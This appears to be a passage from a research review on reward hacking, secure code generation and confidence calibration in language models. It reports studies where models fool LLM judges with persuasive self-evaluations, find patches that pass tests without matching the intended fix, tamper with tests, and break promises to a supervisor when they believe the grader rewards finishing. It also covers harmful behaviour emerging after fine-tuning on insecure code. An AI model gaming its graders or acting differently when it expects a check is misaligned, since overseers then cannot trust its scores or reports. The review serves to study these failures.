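Models can also persuade the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. A model might fool a judge of code in the same way, by claiming in a comment that a function cleans its input.

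*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures such gaming with a stronger judge from a different model family. Every 20 training steps, both judges grade the same answers, and the researchers count the criteria that the training judge accepts but the stronger judge rejects. The stronger judge thus serves as a second detector during training, though the paper acknowledges that it can also be wrong.

Tests that run the code are harder to fool with persuasive wording, but they also have gaps. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models searched for patches that would pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified but behave differently from the official solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22.4% of 49 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%. Some of these patches may be acceptable, since a solution can differ from the official one without being wrong. Still,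 the more capable model got around the same tests far more often, so a check that is hard for one model to game may be easy for a later one.

### Models that do what the grader rewards

*How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* ran a mild version of the ordinary-setting test by rewriting the comments in coding tasks as informal questions from a beginner. The share of code that CodeQL classed as secure fell from 89.0% to 86.3% for SafeCoder, and by about 9 points from 93.7% for SVEN. Most of the security that CodeQL had measured therefore remained after the change of wording. The drops were larger when the comments told the model to do something unsafe, such as turn off input checks, but a model that complies may just be following instructions.

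A model may also change its behaviour according to what it expects a grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards security, a model with a real habit of writing secure code looks the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved from a training run without safety training.

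The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The documents never described how a model behaves, so neither copy had any behaviour to imitate.

Both copies then faced a coding task that required a file-editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The last column is the difference between the copies' log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), calculated from the two percentages.

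| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An evaluator who saw only that result would think the late version was much more honest than the early one.

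The pattern also appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict was between two of those three, the results changed much less across versions. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

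Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. When Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to tamper with its tests, the grader's preference shifted the model's style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and vigji's smaller experiment on Olmo 3 did not show the same trend. Fine-tuning on invented documents might also change a model in unintended ways. But the difference between 87% and 9% is very large, and Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations, including the possibility that later versions absorb the documents better.

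This complicates the obvious remedy of adding a grader for an unrewarded quality. A security grader could teach a model to write secure code everywhere, or only where a security check seems likely. The scores would be the same in either case, in training and on any evaluation that resembles it. Højmark and colleagues hypothesize that alignment training may increasingly teach such models to satisfy the grader without changing what they do elsewhere.

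The study did not test security, but its method could. One copy of a security-trained model would learn that graders check for vulnerabilities while users want the shortest code, and the other copy would learn the reverse. If both copies wrote equally secure code, the habit would not depend on the grader.

### Insecure code and unrelated behaviour

Training a model to write insecure code can change more than its code, so security is not a self-contained habit. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

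The wider change did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but framed as educational, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause it. A plausible explanation is that a model learns something about the kind of assistant that would give such an answer, and slipping a vulnerability into a stranger's program suggests malice in a way that showing one to a student does not.

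So the security of a model's code can be tied to its general behaviour, but the educational version shows that it doesn't have to be. The experiment also doesn't show that training on secure code makes models more honest or more careful, only that it didn't make them harmful. And it gives no reason to think that an ordinary model that fails to clean a log message is malicious, because Betley and colleagues deliberately trained on vulnerable answers, whereas ordinary training mixes secure and insecure code.

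The framing result is useful for curing insecure code because training examples may teach more than the code they contain. The apparent reason for a repair could affect how widely a model applies the habit. That might help explain why *SecPI*, which trains on the reasoning behind secure code, also helped with new weaknesses, but nobody has shown that this is the cause.

### Does stated confidence reflect what a model knows?

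Training a model to state its confidence could hide the fault by teaching it a stock phrase. A model that is right on 60% of questions and always says "60% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell which answers to trust. Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, often with a score called AUROC, the chance that a random right answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one. A model that always uses the stock phrase scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and a perfect score is 1.

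The reward that Damani and colleagues used in RLCR does favour discrimination. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the rest. Stating the correct chance for each question earns an average of 0.45 per question, while stating 60% every time earns 0.36. A model that can tell easy questions from hard ones should therefore learn to state higher confidence on the easy ones.

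Nearly three quarters of RLCR's gain in calibration over the right-or-wrong reward carried over to new kinds of question. This doesn't entirely rule out that the model gives a stock confidence figure, because a model that always said "60%" would be fairly well calibrated on any set where it was right about 60% of the time.

The abstention experiment by Shi and colleagues is more convincing on this point. The habit of abstaining carried over from mathematics to factual questions. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly held up, and it would have fallen if the models had learned to say "I don't know" indiscriminately.

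Researchers can also fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts something, such as whether an answer is right, from a model's internal activity. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that probes on a forecasting model gave better-calibrated probabilities than those the model stated. If the model already contains a usable signal, training may only need to teach it to report that signal.

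*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) provides some evidence that such training can cure the fault. Training a model to state its confidence made it much better calibrated but left its internal representations almost unchanged. The paper concludes that the training sharpened a signal the model already had. This does not prove a cure, since learning a stock phrase might also leave the representations unchanged. Training the model instead to mark uncertain passages as it wrote changed the later layers of the network considerably.

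Other results are less encouraging. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that, on its task, a model's stated confidence worked like a yes-or-no judgement of whether the output looked plausible, even though a probe could tell when the model was working from corrupted input. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to train a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to state how often it gave the same answer. The preregistered version failed, and the training worked only after the researchers changed it.

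The internal confidence signal may not be very good either. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), probes could partly predict both the confidence a model stated and a separate, calibrated measure of its confidence, but they distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. The model's decisions to abstain followed its confidence rather than any better hidden knowledge of whether it was right. Even if such a model were trained to report its internal confidence faithfully, its reports would still often be wrong about which answers to trust.

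*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trains reasoning models to state the confidence that a probe estimates from their hidden states, so that users no longer need the probe. It also cites earlier work in which probes generalised poorly to new data. Like other detectors, a probe misses some errors, and a model trained to match it could miss the same ones.
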